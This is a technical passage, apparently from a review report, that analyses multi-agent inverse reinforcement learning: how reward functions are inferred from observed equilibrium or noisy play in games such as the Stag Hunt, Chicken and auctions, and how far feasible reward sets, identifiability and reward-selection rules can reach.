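Fu and colleagues prove that, given utility matching, the observed policies in any Markov game form an equilibrium of the recovered rewards to within ε. They prove a more useful result for one-shot games, which is that if the N demonstrators are within δ of a Nash equilibrium under their true rewards, agents retrained on the recovered rewards are within 2Nε + δ of a Nash equilibrium under those same true rewards. This holds even if the analyst doesn't know the true rewards.

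The proof replaces the demonstrators with retrained agents one at a time. In a one-shot game, the other players' policies affect only the reward an agent faces, and the class includes every reward that could arise this way. Each replacement therefore changes any agent's payoff by at most ε. In a Markov game, replacing one agent also changes how often the others reach each state, so the argument no longer holds. Fu and colleagues leave a general guarantee for Markov games as an open problem.

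From (Stag, Stag), the reduction infers that each hunter prefers Stag to Hare whatever the partner does, which makes (Stag, Stag) the only equilibrium. Some rewards that depend on both hunters' actions fit the same observation but also make (Stag, Hare) an equilibrium. The reduction rules this out in a one-shot game because each hunter's reward depends only on their own action, so neither hunter's best choice depends on the other's.

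Utility matching is hard to achieve when agents randomise. In the hunters' mixed equilibrium, any reward that explains the behaviour makes the two animals equally worth hunting, so an agent trained on it has no reason to hunt Stag a quarter of the time instead of always. Methods that assume noisy choice avoid this problem. *Multi-Agent Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2018) proves a related result: the multi-agent problem separates into one imitation problem per agent if each demonstrator's policy is the unique best response to the others and the penalty on rewards is a sum of one term per agent. Without noise or a bonus for randomness, a randomised policy is never a unique best response.

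Errors in the estimated policies can also increase the utility-matching error. Let c be the largest error, across all agents and states, in the estimated probability of any set of actions. Fu and colleagues prove that the utility-matching error grows from ε to at most ε + 2r_max·Nc/(1 − γ)², where r_max is the largest possible reward. With two players, rewards between 0 and 1, γ = 0.96 and c = 0.01, the added term is 25, which is also the most any policy could earn. The actual error may be far smaller, but the bound is useful in a long game only if the policy estimates are extremely accurate.

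Inferring each agent's reward separately also wastes evidence when the analyst knows that the rewards are linked. In a zero-sum game, player 2's choices are evidence about player 1's reward, but a method that studies player 1 alone doesn't use them. *Comparison of Multi-agent and Single-agent Inverse Learning on a Simulated Soccer Example* tests the two approaches against each other. One player used a reward averaged over the opponent's policy, inferred by a single-agent method. The other used a reward inferred from the minimax conditions on both players. Each computed a minimax policy from its own reward, and they played 5,000 rounds under each of three ball-exchange rates. The player with the multi-agent reward won every decided game with the vaguest and the best prior means, and between 62% and 77% of them with the intermediate one.

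This is strong evidence against reusing an averaged reward in a new contest, but it doesn't isolate the effect of inferring each agent's reward separately. The opponent no longer followed the policy over which the single-agent method had averaged. Minimax policies are also often randomised, which the paper lists as a difficulty for single-agent methods.

### Keep-Away and Chicken

Fu and colleagues tested the reduction in Keep-Away, a simulated game that their stronger theorem does not cover. In the game, an agent tries to reach a landmark while an adversary pushes it away. They compared the reduction with copying the demonstrators directly and with MA-GAIL, the method from the 2018 paper, which trains all the agents together. Over ten runs, the average Nash gap was 0.067 for the reduction, 0.032 for copying and 0.033 for MA-GAIL. The demonstrators had a gap of 0.011, and agents that moved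 at random had a gap of 41.3.

Fu and colleagues judge the three methods roughly equivalent. The Nash gaps support this, but the agent trying to reach the landmark scored −6.50 on average under the reduction, against −3.84 for the demonstrator and about −3.9 under the other two methods. The pair may have settled into a different equilibrium. Fu and colleagues may also have missed some profitable deviations, because they searched by gradient descent, which can miss better policies far from the current one.

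The game of Chicken shows how little a successful explanation may say about the game. Two drivers approach a junction, and each can swerve or go straight. A driver who goes straight while the other swerves gets 1 and the other loses 1, but if both go straight they crash and lose 10 each. From demonstrations in which driver 1 swerves and driver 2 goes straight, the reduction recovered these rewards:

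| | Swerve | Straight |
|---|---|---|
| Driver 1 | 0.255 | −0.245 |
| Driver 2 | −0.233 | 0.267 |

The rewards reproduce the demonstrations with a Nash gap of zero. But under these rewards, driver 1 prefers to swerve and driver 2 prefers to go straight, whatever the other does, so the two never have a conflict. An agent trained on driver 2's reward would go straight against any opponent. If two such agents met, each would lose 10, whereas an agent that swerved would lose only 1.

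### What averaging discards

The trouble in Chicken follows from the averaging itself. Let player 1 be a noisy agent whose partner follows ν. Player 1's action values satisfy

Q̄(s, a) = R̄(s, a) + γ Σ_s′ P̄(s′ | s, a) V(s′),

where V is computed from Q̄ in turn. The full reward R enters only through its average R̄. Now take a second reward R′ = R + Δ, where the added term averages to zero under the observed opponent mix:

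Σ_b ν(b | s) Δ(s, a, b) = 0 for every s and a.

Both rewards have the same average, so they give the same action values and the same behaviour in every state. No quantity of demonstrations with this partner can tell them apart. If the partner switches to another mix ν̃, the averages differ by

Σ_b [ν̃(b | s) − ν(b | s)] Δ(s, a, b),

which is generally not zero, and the two rewards can then recommend different actions.

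With ten actions per player, Δ has 90 free numbers in each state. The shift in the average reward is at most the largest absolute entry of Δ times the sum of the absolute changes in the partner's probabilities, so it is limited when the partner changes only a little. But Δ can be very large for an action the original partner almost never takes, since that action hardly affects the original average. A new partner who takes it often can therefore shift the average reward the most.

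Freihaut and Ramponi derive the same limit on what can be inferred from behaviour and connect it to the induced problem of Fu and colleagues. They also construct a Markov version of the Stag Hunt in which agents are retrained on a non-constant reward that fits one observed equilibrium. The retrained agents can end up with a Nash gap of order 1/(1 − γ), the largest order possible with bounded rewards. This example doesn't contradict the one-shot theorem of Fu and colleagues, because that theorem concerns agents retrained separately, while the reward in the example may depend on the joint action.

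The Nash gap can hide the problem, because it measures what an agent could gain by changing its policy while the others keep theirs. *Learning Rewards in Strategic Games* (Bergerault, Kone and Ramponi, 2026) instead studies a leader who commits to a policy and a noisy follower who responds to it. For example, rangers might announce a patrol, and poachers then decide where to go. The leader wants to learn the follower's reward so that it can choose a better policy, and the follower will respond to that policy too. The paper measures success as the leader's loss from not knowing the true reward.

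Bergerault and colleagues prove that for any given noise level there is a game in which observing the follower's responses to one fixed leader policy isn't enough. Whatever that policy is, and however many responses the leader sees, no algorithm can guarantee with a probability above one half that the leader's loss will fall below a certain positive constant. This is a worst-case result and doesn't imply that every game is like this. To address the problem, they have the leader vary its policy deliberately. Each new policy averages the follower's reward with different weights, so it can reveal differences that the earlier policies hid.

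### Auctions

Fu and colleagues had suggested similar evidence, in which the same agent plays against different opponents. Their goal, which they call player-agnostic rationality, is that whatever policies the others adopt, the best payoff an agent can get under the recovered reward must be within ε of the best it can get under the true one. Taken literally, this rejects a reward that differs from the true one by an added constant, although the constant has no effect on play. In their experiments they pursue the goal differently, by restricting the class of rewards until each possible equilibrium behaviour corresponds to only one reward in it.

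Auctions suit this approach. In a first-price auction, the highest bidder wins and pays its own bid. If a bidder values the item at v and a bid of b wins with probability G(b), the expected payoff is (v − b)G(b). At the best bid the derivative is zero, so

v = b + G(b)/G′(b).

An analyst who has seen many auctions can estimate G, the distribution of the rivals' highest bid, and use it to calculate the bidder's valuation v. If the rivals' highest bid is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 10, then G(b) = b/10, and a bid of 4 implies a valuation of 8. The rivals affect the bidder's problem only through G, so this is an induced single-agent problem. The valuation remains correct when the rivals change, because it describes the bidder alone. The method works because the analyst already knows how valuation, price and winning combine into a payoff, and needs to find only the valuation.

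Fu and colleagues simulated four bidders whose private valuations varied from auction to auction around means of 1.0, 1.33, 1.66 and 2.0. They used first-price auctions, second-price auctions (the winner pays the second-highest bid) and generalised second-price auctions, which search engines use to sell several advertising slots at once. In all three, the estimated means approached the true ones. To give the algorithm usable gradients, the simulations smoothed the auction rules so that the highest bidder was the most likely to win but not certain to. The identification theorems they cite concern auctions without this smoothing.

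In a first-price auction, they then lowered the mean valuations of player 1's three rivals by 1 and measured player 1's average payoff after everyone had adjusted. The exception was the "copied strategy", in which player 1 kept bidding as it had against the original rivals.

| Player 1's strategy | Original rivals | Weaker rivals |
|---|---|---|
| Equilibrium play with the true valuation | 0.257 | 0.464 |
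| Equilibrium play with a recovered valuation | 0.252 | 0.458 |
| Equilibrium play with a neural-network reward | 0.223 | 0.366 |
| Copied strategy | 0.208 | 0.386 |

With the recovered valuation, player 1 earned 99% of what it would have earned with the true one. With the neural network, which could represent many kinds of payoff, it earned only 79%. That was no better than copying the old strategy, although the results of copying varied a great deal between runs. (The paper gives both five and ten as the number of runs.) The gain against new opponents therefore came from knowing the form of the payoff, not from inferring a reward alone. In most interactions, an analyst knows much less about that form than in an auction.

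### Averaging the action values

The reduction works with any single-agent method that has the utility-matching property. For games with discrete actions, Haynam and colleagues adapted one such method, IQ-Learn, to several agents, producing Multi-Agent Marginal Q-Learning (MAMQL). IQ-Learn searches over action values instead of rewards. This saves computation because a set of action values immediately gives a noisy agent's policy, whereas the analyst must solve a reinforcement-learning problem to get a policy from a candidate reward.

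MAMQL proceeds as follows:

1. For each agent i, a neural network called a critic estimates Q̄_i(s, a_i), the total reward the agent can expect from its own action a_i when the others follow their policies.
2. The critic gives the agent's policy, with the probability of each action proportional to exp(Q̄_i(s, a_i)/λ). It also gives the value of the state to a noisy agent, V_i(s) = λ log Σ_a exp(Q̄_i(s, a)/λ).
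3. Subtracting the discounted value of the next state from an action value leaves the immediate reward that the critic implies, Q̄_i(s, a_i) − γE[V_i(s′)]. The expectation covers both the others' actions and the next state.
4. Training raises the implied rewards of demonstrated actions while holding down the values of states, so the critic learns to rate those actions above their alternatives.
5. A separate loss then fits an explicit reward function to the trained critics.

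The expectation in the third step takes a lot of computation. With ten agents and five actions each, the other nine have 5⁹ joint actions, almost two million. Haynam and colleagues replace the full sum with a single sample of the others' actions, which makes the computation manageable but biases the estimate. Applying a nonlinear function to the average is one source of such bias. Suppose the next state is worth 0 or 10 with equal probability. The average is 5 and its square is 25, but squaring one sample at a time gives 0 or 100, which averages to 50. Repeating the calculation on more data doesn't remove this difference, which shrinks only if the other agents become more predictable.

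The critic averages over the partner's actions, and the final fit cannot recover the information this removes. In a one-shot game there is no next state, so the implied reward is Q̄_i(a_i), which does not depend on the partner's action. A reward function fitted to these values would therefore value Stag equally whatever the partner did, even if the analyst supplied the joint action as an input. MAMQL's results in simulated games are thus evidence mainly about behaviour with partners like those in the demonstrations.

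### Learning from recordings alone

Experimenters who study animals usually have a fixed set of recordings and no simulator in which to try out new policies. MAMQL's reported training procedure draws new runs of the game. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *MA-UITD*, present a method that uses the recordings only and also handles continuous actions, such as a movement of any length in any direction. They assume that agent i's reward depends on the state it arrives in and has the form

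r_i(s′) = Φ(s′) · w_i.

All the agents share the features Φ, and the weights w_i express what agent i cares about. A neural network learns both the features and the weights.

The method centres on the successor features Ψ̄_i(s, a_i), the discounted total of each feature that agent i expects after taking action a_i in state s. These totals are averaged over the agent's belief about what the others will do. Suppose one feature records being at a feeder and another being near a partner. If moving left gives expected discounted totals of 3 and 5, and the agent's weights w_i are 1 and 0.2, then the value of moving left is 3 × 1 + 5 × 0.2 = 4. In general, Q̄_i = Ψ̄_i · w_i, and the agent chooses noisily according to these values.

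Training alternates between two objectives. The first concerns behaviour: it compares the action an agent took with several alternatives and adjusts Ψ̄_i and w_i until the real action tends to have the highest value. This avoids a sum over infinitely many continuous actions. (With discrete actions the method uses the exact choice probabilities.) The second objective makes the values consistent over time. For two consecutive recorded steps, it moves Ψ̄_i(s, a_i) towards

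Φ(s′) + γΨ̄_i(s′, a_i′),

where s′ and a_i′ are the state and action that followed. The recorded transition already reflects what the other agents did and how the environment responded, so the analyst needs neither a model of the opponents nor known dynamics. After training, Φ and w_i give the reward directly, and no separate fit is necessary.

Zhang and colleagues express assumptions about strategic reasoning through each agent's belief about what the others will do. In a quantal response equilibrium, this belief matches the others' actual policies. An agent that reasons only a few steps ahead would instead expect the others to reason one step less. But the algorithm takes beliefs from the recorded behaviour, so it assumes that every agent predicts the others correctly on average. If a hunter chose Hare because it wrongly expected its partner to do so, the method would use the partner's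 actual choice of Stag and infer that the hunter prefers hares even when its partner hunts stag.

The choice of alternative actions can also distort the inferred rewards. When actions are continuous, the first objective compares each observed action with actions the same agent took elsewhere in the recordings. An ideal fit to these comparisons measures how much more common an action is in this state than in general. If a mouse ran twice as often as it stood still in every state, running and standing still would get the same score, even though the mouse clearly prefers running.

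The second objective has a difficulty like MAMQL's, because each update uses only one of the possible next states. Suppose an action is equally likely to lead to a state whose feature value is 1 or a state whose feature value is 0, and the game then ends. The correct successor feature is 0.5. If Ψ̄ has that value, the squared error is smallest when Φ is 0.5 in both states, which removes the difference between their features. Other transitions and the first objective can counteract this, but unpredictable partners make it worse.

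Zhang and colleagues claim only that the rewards they infer are compatible with the demonstrations. They warn that estimates for states outside the demonstrations depend mostly on the form of the network and the penalties used in training. They tested recovery on further runs by the same kinds of demonstrators, and MA-UITD beat MAMQL and MA-AIRL on most measures in discrete-action games.

Zhang and colleagues also applied the method to five pairs of mice that had to go to the same zone to get a reward. In each pair, one mouse had come to lead and the other to follow. An animal might care about almost anything, so they allowed the recovered reward to depend only on each mouse's position and the distance between the two. The leaders' recovered rewards depended mainly on their own location. The followers placed more value on being close to their partner than the leaders did (P = 0.026 at the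 distance tested).

Followers may stay close because they like company, or because they want only the reward and the leader knows where to go. The model sums separate terms for position and distance, so it cannot fully express a payoff that exists only when both mice are in the right zone. In the recordings, each follower is with a leader that heads for the reward. An experimenter could separate the two explanations by pairing the follower with a mouse that wanders elsewhere. A follower that valued company would stay with that mouse, while one that wanted only the reward would have no reason to.

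## The case for recovering a set of rewards instead of one

The recordings of the mice fit both a follower that likes company and a follower that wants only the reward. An analyst who reports just one of these explanations adds an assumption to the data. The analyst can instead report the feasible reward set, which contains every reward function under which the observed behaviour is an equilibrium. If the agents were in equilibrium, their true rewards are in this set, so the analyst can rely on any conclusion that holds for all its members.

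### What one equilibrium reveals

Freihaut and Ramponi define the set for a single observed Nash equilibrium π. It contains the rewards for which

Vⁱ(πⁱ, π⁻ⁱ; s) ≥ Vⁱ(π̃ⁱ, π⁻ⁱ; s)

for every agent i, every state s and every alternative policy π̃ⁱ. Only one agent's policy changes in each comparison, so the definition never tests what would happen if two agents changed together.

For a pure equilibrium, one can write every member of the set explicitly. With a as the joint action,

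Rⁱ(s, a) = Vⁱ(s) − γ Σ_s′ P(s′ | s, a) Vⁱ(s′) − Aⁱ(s, a).

Vⁱ can be any function of the state. The two terms that contain it are potential shaping, the adjustment that cancels over a run. Aⁱ is the amount agent i loses, compared with equilibrium play, when the agents take joint action a once and then return to the equilibrium. It obeys three rules:

- If every agent takes its equilibrium action, Aⁱ is zero.
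- If agent i alone departs from the equilibrium, Aⁱ is zero or positive.
- If any other agent departs from it, Aⁱ can be any number.

Freihaut and Ramponi's printed formula also sets Aⁱ to zero in the last case. This must be a slip, because it would exclude the Stag Hunt by requiring a hunter left alone with a stag to earn as much as one with a partner. They leave these payoffs free in their worked example. With two players and ten actions each, 90 of a player's 100 rewards in each state fall under the last case.

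The example gives two games that fit an observation of (Stag, Stag). The table lists player 1's rewards, and player 2's are the same with the roles swapped.

| Joint action | What the observation implies | Game A | Game B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both Stag | At least the reward for own Hare, partner Stag | 2 | 2 |
| Own Hare, partner Stag | At most the reward for both Stag | 0 | 2 |
| Own Stag, partner Hare | Nothing | 0 | −1 |
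| Both Hare | Nothing | −1 | −10 |

In Game A, Stag is the better choice whatever the partner does, so (Hare, Hare) is no longer an equilibrium. Game B uses the reward described earlier, which also makes either mismatch an equilibrium and so turns a game about coordinating into one about avoiding each other. However, the mismatches are equilibria only because of an exact tie. If the reward for hunting hares beside a stag hunter were 1.99 instead of 2, the hare hunter would switch to Stag, and neither mismatch would be an equilibrium.

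### Costly new equilibria

Freihaut and Ramponi prove in Proposition 3.4 that agents trained on a reward from the set can reach a Nash gap of order 1/(1 − γ) in the true game. Their proof uses a Markov game that they call a Stag Hunt, but its payoffs are those of the Battle of the Sexes, in which two players want to meet but prefer different places.

Suppose two friends choose, without talking, between a concert and a film. Their choices earn them an immediate reward and also determine which state they stay in from then on. An observer sees both go to the concert and recovers a reward that fits this behaviour. In the table, each pair lists player 1's reward first, and the later rewards are the same for both players.

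| Player 1, player 2 | True reward at once | True reward per later step | Recovered reward at once | Recovered reward per later step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concert, Concert | 3, 2 | 1 | 2, 2 | 1 |
| Concert, Film | 0, 0 | 0 | −1, 2 | 1 |
| Film, Concert | 0, 0 | 0 | 2, −1 | 1 |
| Film, Film | 2, 3 | 1 | −2, −2 | −1 |

Under the recovered rewards, (Concert, Concert) is still an equilibrium. But if player 1 goes to the concert, player 2 gets 2 immediately and 1 per step afterwards, whichever event player 2 chooses. Player 1 would lose by switching to the film, so (Concert, Film) is also an equilibrium. By the same reasoning, so is (Film, Concert).

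In the true game, friends who choose different events get no reward, either immediately or later. From (Concert, Film), either friend could gain 2 + γ/(1 − γ) by joining the other, which is 11 when γ is 0.9 and 101 when γ is 0.99. If a learning algorithm is equally likely to find each of the recovered game's three pure equilibria, it ends at a bad one two-thirds of the time.

Freihaut and Ramponi state the proposition for any algorithm that returns a non-constant compatible reward, but their proof gives only one such reward. An algorithm could instead give each agent 1 for its own observed action in each state and 0 for any other action. This reward is also compatible and non-constant, but its only equilibrium is the observed one, which has a Nash gap of zero. The proof therefore shows that compatibility alone doesn't guarantee a small Nash gap, but it doesn't show that every way of choosing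 a compatible reward fails.

The bad equilibria in the proof also depend on exact ties. Under the recovered rewards, the concert is never worse than the film for either friend, and it is better if the other friend goes to the film. A learner that occasionally makes mistakes would therefore drift back to (Concert, Concert).

The danger does not depend on ties, as a small change to the hunters' game shows. Suppose the hunters choose once, get nothing immediately, and then each receive a fixed income at every later step: 1 if both chose Stag, 0.5 if they differed, and 0 if both chose Hare. The only equilibrium is (Stag, Stag). No hunter can move from there to the both-Hare state by deviating alone, so observing (Stag, Stag) does not restrict the income in that state. If the analyst guesses 1, then (Hare, Hare) becomes an equilibrium of the recovered game, and a hunter who switched to Stag alone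 would lose half their income. In the true game, the same switch would gain the hunter 0.5γ/(1 − γ), or 49.5 when γ is 0.99.

Freihaut and Ramponi also tested their construction numerically. They computed an equilibrium, chose a reward that made it an equilibrium, listed the equilibria of the recovered game and picked one at random. They then measured how much a player could gain by deviating from it in the original game. Over 10,000 repetitions, they found new equilibria where such a gain was possible. With noisy agents, they found no new pure equilibria.

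They do not specify how they drew the rewards or whether the observed equilibria were pure, and both affect the result. When each player has two actions and the observed equilibrium is pure, a new mismatched equilibrium requires an exact tie, which randomly drawn rewards would almost never produce. When the observed equilibrium is mixed, a new mismatched equilibrium can arise without a tie. In the hunters' mixed equilibrium, each chooses Stag a quarter of the time and is indifferent between the animals. If we reverse the sign of every reward, they remain indifferent, so the reversed rewards also fit, but the reversed game's pure equilibria are the two mismatches.

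### Requiring every equilibrium to fit

Freihaut and Ramponi propose a narrower set, containing only rewards under which every equilibrium of the true game remains an equilibrium. In the Stag Hunt this helps a great deal. Let d_S be a hunter's advantage from choosing Stag over Hare when the partner hunts Stag, and d_H the advantage from choosing Hare over Stag when the partner hunts Hare. The two pure equilibria require that neither advantage is negative. The mixed equilibrium requires ¼d_S = ¾d_H, so d_S must be exactly three times d_H, as it is in the true game. Games A and B both violate these conditions. The analyst still doesn't know the scale of the rewards or any bonus that depends only on the partner's action. (Freihaut and Ramponi write the requirement with a strict inequality, which no mixed equilibrium can satisfy, because a player who randomises is indifferent. The calculation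 here allows equality.)

A list of equilibria is easy to use, since each one adds linear inequalities, but it is hard to obtain. The analyst can't compute it without the true rewards, and even with them the computation can be intractable. Observation may not supply the list either, since hunters who have settled on stags never show that they could also have settled on hares. But sometimes different groups reveal different equilibria of roughly the same game, as drivers in Britain and France do by keeping to opposite sides of the road.

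A complete list of equilibria may still not be enough. In the hunters' game with permanent incomes, the list contains only (Stag, Stag), so the narrower definition still admits the reward that makes (Hare, Hare) an equilibrium. To exclude that reward, the definition would also have to forbid equilibria that are not on the list, and the analyst would have to find all the equilibria of each candidate game. Freihaut and Ramponi suggest designing an algorithm that makes the observed equilibrium the only one. Rewarding each agent for its own observed action already does this, but in the Stag Hunt it also eliminates (Hare, Hare), which is a real equilibrium.

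Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, combine evidence in a similar way for a single-agent task. They observe several imperfect demonstrators, assume a limit on how far each falls short of optimal, and keep only the rewards that satisfy every limit. Adding demonstrators never enlarges this set, provided the analyst keeps the earlier limits. But a constant reward always remains in the set, because no demonstrator can fall short when all behaviour earns the same. The analyst therefore still has to choose among rewards, even with many demonstrators.

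### Choosing one reward

*Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids* (Lazzati and Metelli, 2025) compares ways to choose a policy for a single agent when several rewards fit the observed behaviour. Many methods use any reward that fits, though it may not be the right one. Others choose the policy with the smallest worst-case loss across the set of rewards. Lazzati and Metelli prefer to minimise the average loss, weighting the rewards by a prior.

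Suppose an analyst has seen (Stag, Stag), knows that all rewards lie between −1 and 1, and must advise player 1 on what to do with a new partner who always hunts Hare. If the analyst picks an arbitrary reward compatible with the observation, the best action under it may be Stag or Hare. Minimising the greatest loss leads to a coin toss. Under a uniform prior, player 1's average rewards with a partner who hunts Stag are 1/3 for Stag and −1/3 for Hare, but with a partner who hunts Hare they are 0 for both, so the analyst has no preference. In the true game player 1 should hunt Hare, but the observation contains no evidence for this, and no rule for choosing a reward can supply it.

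A uniform prior over rewards can also make some policies more likely than others before the analyst has seen any behaviour, as Lazzati and Metelli prove. Suppose an agent can either stay where it is forever or move to a room with two activities and repeat one of them forever. If the future matters much more than the present, moving is best under about two-thirds of the possible rewards, because only one of the two activities has to be better than staying. The prior therefore makes moving more likely than staying, even though it gives every reward the same weight.

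Lazzati and Metelli instead use a uniform prior over rewards for which two quantities stay within fixed bounds: the value of optimal behaviour and the amount by which each action falls short of the best one. This prior gives equal weight to every deterministic policy in the environment where the demonstrations took place, though not necessarily in a new one. They then calculate the centroid, the average of all the rewards in the resulting bounded part of the feasible set. For an optimal demonstrator who doesn't randomise, and after rescaling, the centroid has a very simple form in the states the demonstrator visited:

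r(s, a) = 1 if the demonstrator takes action a in state s, and 0 otherwise.

In their algorithm, every action in an unvisited state gets the same reward, 1 divided by the number of actions.

An agent that plans with the centroid reward largely repeats the demonstrator's actions. In a simulation on a 10 × 10 grid, Lazzati and Metelli reversed the controls, so that the action for moving right moved the agent left. Planning with the centroid produced a policy close to one designed to match the demonstrator's state and action frequencies as nearly as possible. The centroid rewards the same action even when its effect has changed. It is a reasonable choice for an analyst who knows nothing about the demonstrator's goal, but using it defeats much of the purpose of recovering a reward.

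If the analyst applies this formula to each agent in a game, the resulting reward makes the observed equilibrium the only one. This avoids the bad outcome in Proposition 3.4, but an agent with this reward keeps hunting Stag even when its partner always hunts Hare.

For a single agent, minimising the average loss is the same as planning with the average reward. The loss is the best achievable value minus the value of the chosen policy. The best achievable value doesn't depend on which policy is chosen, and the chosen policy's value is linear in the reward. This argument doesn't carry over directly to games, because the best value an agent could achieve depends on the policies chosen for the others. The average Nash gap therefore also depends on how the rewards vary around their average. Planning with the average reward still works when the other agents' policies are fixed.

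In their multi-agent experiments, Freihaut and Ramponi use a rule called Max Gap, which starts from a random reward for each agent and selects a nearby compatible reward that makes the observed actions better than the alternatives by the widest margin. In a small grid world, agents trained on such rewards coped better with a new obstacle than agents that copied the demonstrators. The margin also removes ties like those in the concert game, but it covers only deviations by a single agent. If the observed actions were (Stag, Stag), the rule would widen the gap between an agent's rewards for Stag and Hare when the other agent hunts stag, but leave its rewards when the other hunts hare at their random starting values.

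Zhang and colleagues claim only that MA-UITD's rewards are compatible with the demonstrations. They count a reward as compatible if it makes the demonstrated actions more likely than the alternatives, given what each agent expects the others to do. This standard is looser than requiring the reward to be in the feasible set for Nash play, because it compares likelihoods and doesn't require an exact equilibrium.

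To choose among compatible rewards, MA-UITD adds a penalty proportional to the sum of the absolute weights on the reward's features. When two features explain the behaviour about equally well, the penalty tends to keep one and discard the other. That makes the result easier to read, but it isn't evidence that the animal cares about only one. The penalty also depends on how the features are scaled. The method learns the features as well as the weights, so doubling every feature and halving every weight halves the penalty without changing the reward.

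In simulations with continuous actions, the correlation between the recovered and true rewards was 0.83 when two agents cooperated to cover two landmarks, but only 0.34 for an adversary that had to keep another agent away from a landmark. These results are consistent with Zhang and colleagues' modest claim, since a reward selected for compatibility may resemble the true one closely or hardly at all.

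### The objection that the set is too wide

A set that contains a constant reward permits any behaviour in any new situation, so critics can fairly ask how it helps someone who has to program a robot or predict a competitor's next move. The soccer experiments of Lin and colleagues support this objection, since an agent with a vague prior won no games until the analyst added a correct assumption about the form of the reward.

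A method that returns a single reward uses no more evidence than one that returns the whole set. It relies on an assumption to choose that reward, often built into a penalty or a network's starting weights, where readers are less likely to notice it. The set is also less vague than its size suggests, because some of the rewards in it differ only in ways that don't affect play. In a one-shot game, for example, giving an agent a bonus that depends only on its partner's action doesn't change how the agent plays.

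An analyst can also use the set to answer specific questions. If linear inequalities describe the set, linear programming can find the smallest and largest possible values of any quantity that is linear in the rewards, such as the difference between two payoffs. Suppose again that the hunters' rewards lie between −1 and 1 and that the analyst has seen (Stag, Stag). When player 2 hunts stag, player 1's advantage from choosing Stag is between 0 and 2, so a bonus of just over 2 for hunting hares would certainly make player 1 switch. The advantage could be anything from −2 to 2 when player 2 hunts hares, so the analyst can't even predict which animal player 1 would choose. The quickest way to find out is to observe player 1 with a partner who hunts hares.

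## Which games and which behaviour make rewards identifiable

Observing player 1 with a partner who hunts hares would show which animal player 1 prefers to hunt in that case, and noisy choices would also show how strong that preference is. Noise therefore replaces the inequalities that define the feasible reward set with equations. Whether there are enough equations to identify the rewards depends on the form of the rewards and on how many different partners and environments the demonstrations include.

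### What noisy play reveals

Taking logarithms of the formula for a noisy player's choices gives Q̄(s, a) = λ log μ(a | s) + V(s), where V(s) is the value of the state to a noisy agent. Q̄ is also the expected immediate reward plus the discounted value of the next state, so Freihaut and Ramponi obtain

Σ_b ν(b | s) R(s, a, b) = λ log μ(a | s) + V(s) − γ Σ_s′ P̄(s′ | s, a) V(s′).

The left-hand side is player 1's reward averaged over the opponent mix, and P̄ contains the dynamics of player 1's induced problem. An observer who knows λ and γ can estimate everything on the right-hand side except V from demonstrations.

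Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, study the single-agent version of this equation, which has no average over b. They prove that for any policy that gives every action a positive probability, and for any function V, exactly one reward makes that policy optimal and gives it the value V. (The agent's actual value must equal V, because discounting would otherwise make the largest difference between the two smaller than itself, which is impossible.) Behaviour in one environment therefore gives no information about V. There are |S||A| rewards and the policy supplies |S|(|A| − 1) independent numbers, which leaves the |S| values of V free. An analyst who sets V to a constant assumes that the agent cares only about the present, and Cao and colleagues point out that many existing methods do this tacitly.

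The same theorem applies to player 1's induced problem in a game, but the averaging leaves another |S||A|(|B| − 1) numbers free, for a total of |S| + |S||A|(|B| − 1). With one state and ten actions per player, 91 of player 1's 100 rewards remain free. The only improvement from noise is that nine inequalities become nine equations.

Freihaut and Ramponi conclude that, in general-sum games with no further structure, an observer can identify a reward only in this averaged sense. The conclusion does not extend to the LSBRE of Yu and colleagues, in which each agent reacts to the other's actual action.

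### Two hunters with different noise

The hunters' game shows how much the averaged equation can recover and how fragile the result can be. (The calculation is original to this report.) As before, d_S is Stag's advantage over Hare when the other player hunts Stag (true value 3), and d_H is Hare's advantage over Stag when the other player hunts Hare (true value 1). Player 1, with a noise of 2, hunts Stag 78% of the time, and player 2, with a noise of 1, does so 89% of the time.

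Player 1's behaviour gives one equation:

0.89 d_S − 0.11 d_H = 2 log(0.78/0.22) = 2.53.

The true values satisfy it, apart from rounding, but so do 2.84 and 0, or 4 and 9.4. If the observer knows that the two hunters have the same payoffs, player 2's behaviour gives a second equation:

0.78 d_S − 0.22 d_H = log(0.89/0.11) = 2.09.

Solving the two gives

d_S = (0.22 × 2.53 − 0.11 × 2.09)/(0.89 − 0.78) ≈ 3.0,

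d_H = (0.78 × 2.53 − 0.89 × 2.09)/(0.89 − 0.78) ≈ 1.0.

Both formulas divide by the difference between the two opponent mixes, which is only 0.11, so small errors in the data become large errors in the payoffs. If the observer records player 1's 0.78 as 0.80, the estimates become 3.6 and 4.0, and the second is four times its true value. An agent with the true payoffs should hunt Stag whenever its partner does so more than 25% of the time, but an agent trained on the mistaken estimates would require 52%. An error of 0.02 in the observed frequency is not unusual, since that is the standard error after about 430 rounds.

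The observer also relied on the hunters having different amounts of noise. If both had a noise of 1, both would hunt Stag 94% of the time. Their equations would be identical, and the observer could not separate d_S from d_H even with unlimited data.

### Noisy and Nash demonstrations compared

Freihaut and Ramponi repeated their simulation of the concert game with noisy friends. They found the equilibrium by updating each player's policy in turn until neither policy changed. The recovered rewards correlated significantly more strongly with the true ones, in both value and rank order, than when the friends played a Nash equilibrium. Unlike the Nash demonstrations, the noisy ones led to no new pure equilibria.

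The higher correlations are expected when equations replace inequalities. The absence of new equilibria is harder to generalise. Freihaut and Ramponi write that noisy play ensures no new equilibria appear in simple games, but even in the concert game, the averaged equation permits rewards that create them.

With a noise of 2, player 1 goes to the concert 54% of the time and player 2 does so 46% of the time. Player 1's expected advantage from the concert is 0.31. Player 1 would behave in exactly the same way with a reward of 0 for going to the same event as player 2, 1 for seeing the film while player 2 is at the concert, and 1.43 for attending the concert while player 2 is at the film, because the expected advantage of the concert would still be 0.54 × 1.43 − 0.46 × 1 = 0.31. If player 2's reward is the mirror image, the friends go to different events in every pure equilibrium of the recovered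 game. An analyst may or may not recover such a reward, depending on the rule for choosing among rewards that fit the behaviour.

### When noise makes the equilibrium unique

Freihaut and Ramponi claim that noisy play has a unique equilibrium, citing *Exploration-exploitation in multi-agent competition* (Leonardos, Piliouras and Spendlove, 2021), whose title refers to competitive games. The Stag Hunt and the concert game are coordination games, and both have more than one equilibrium when there is too little noise.

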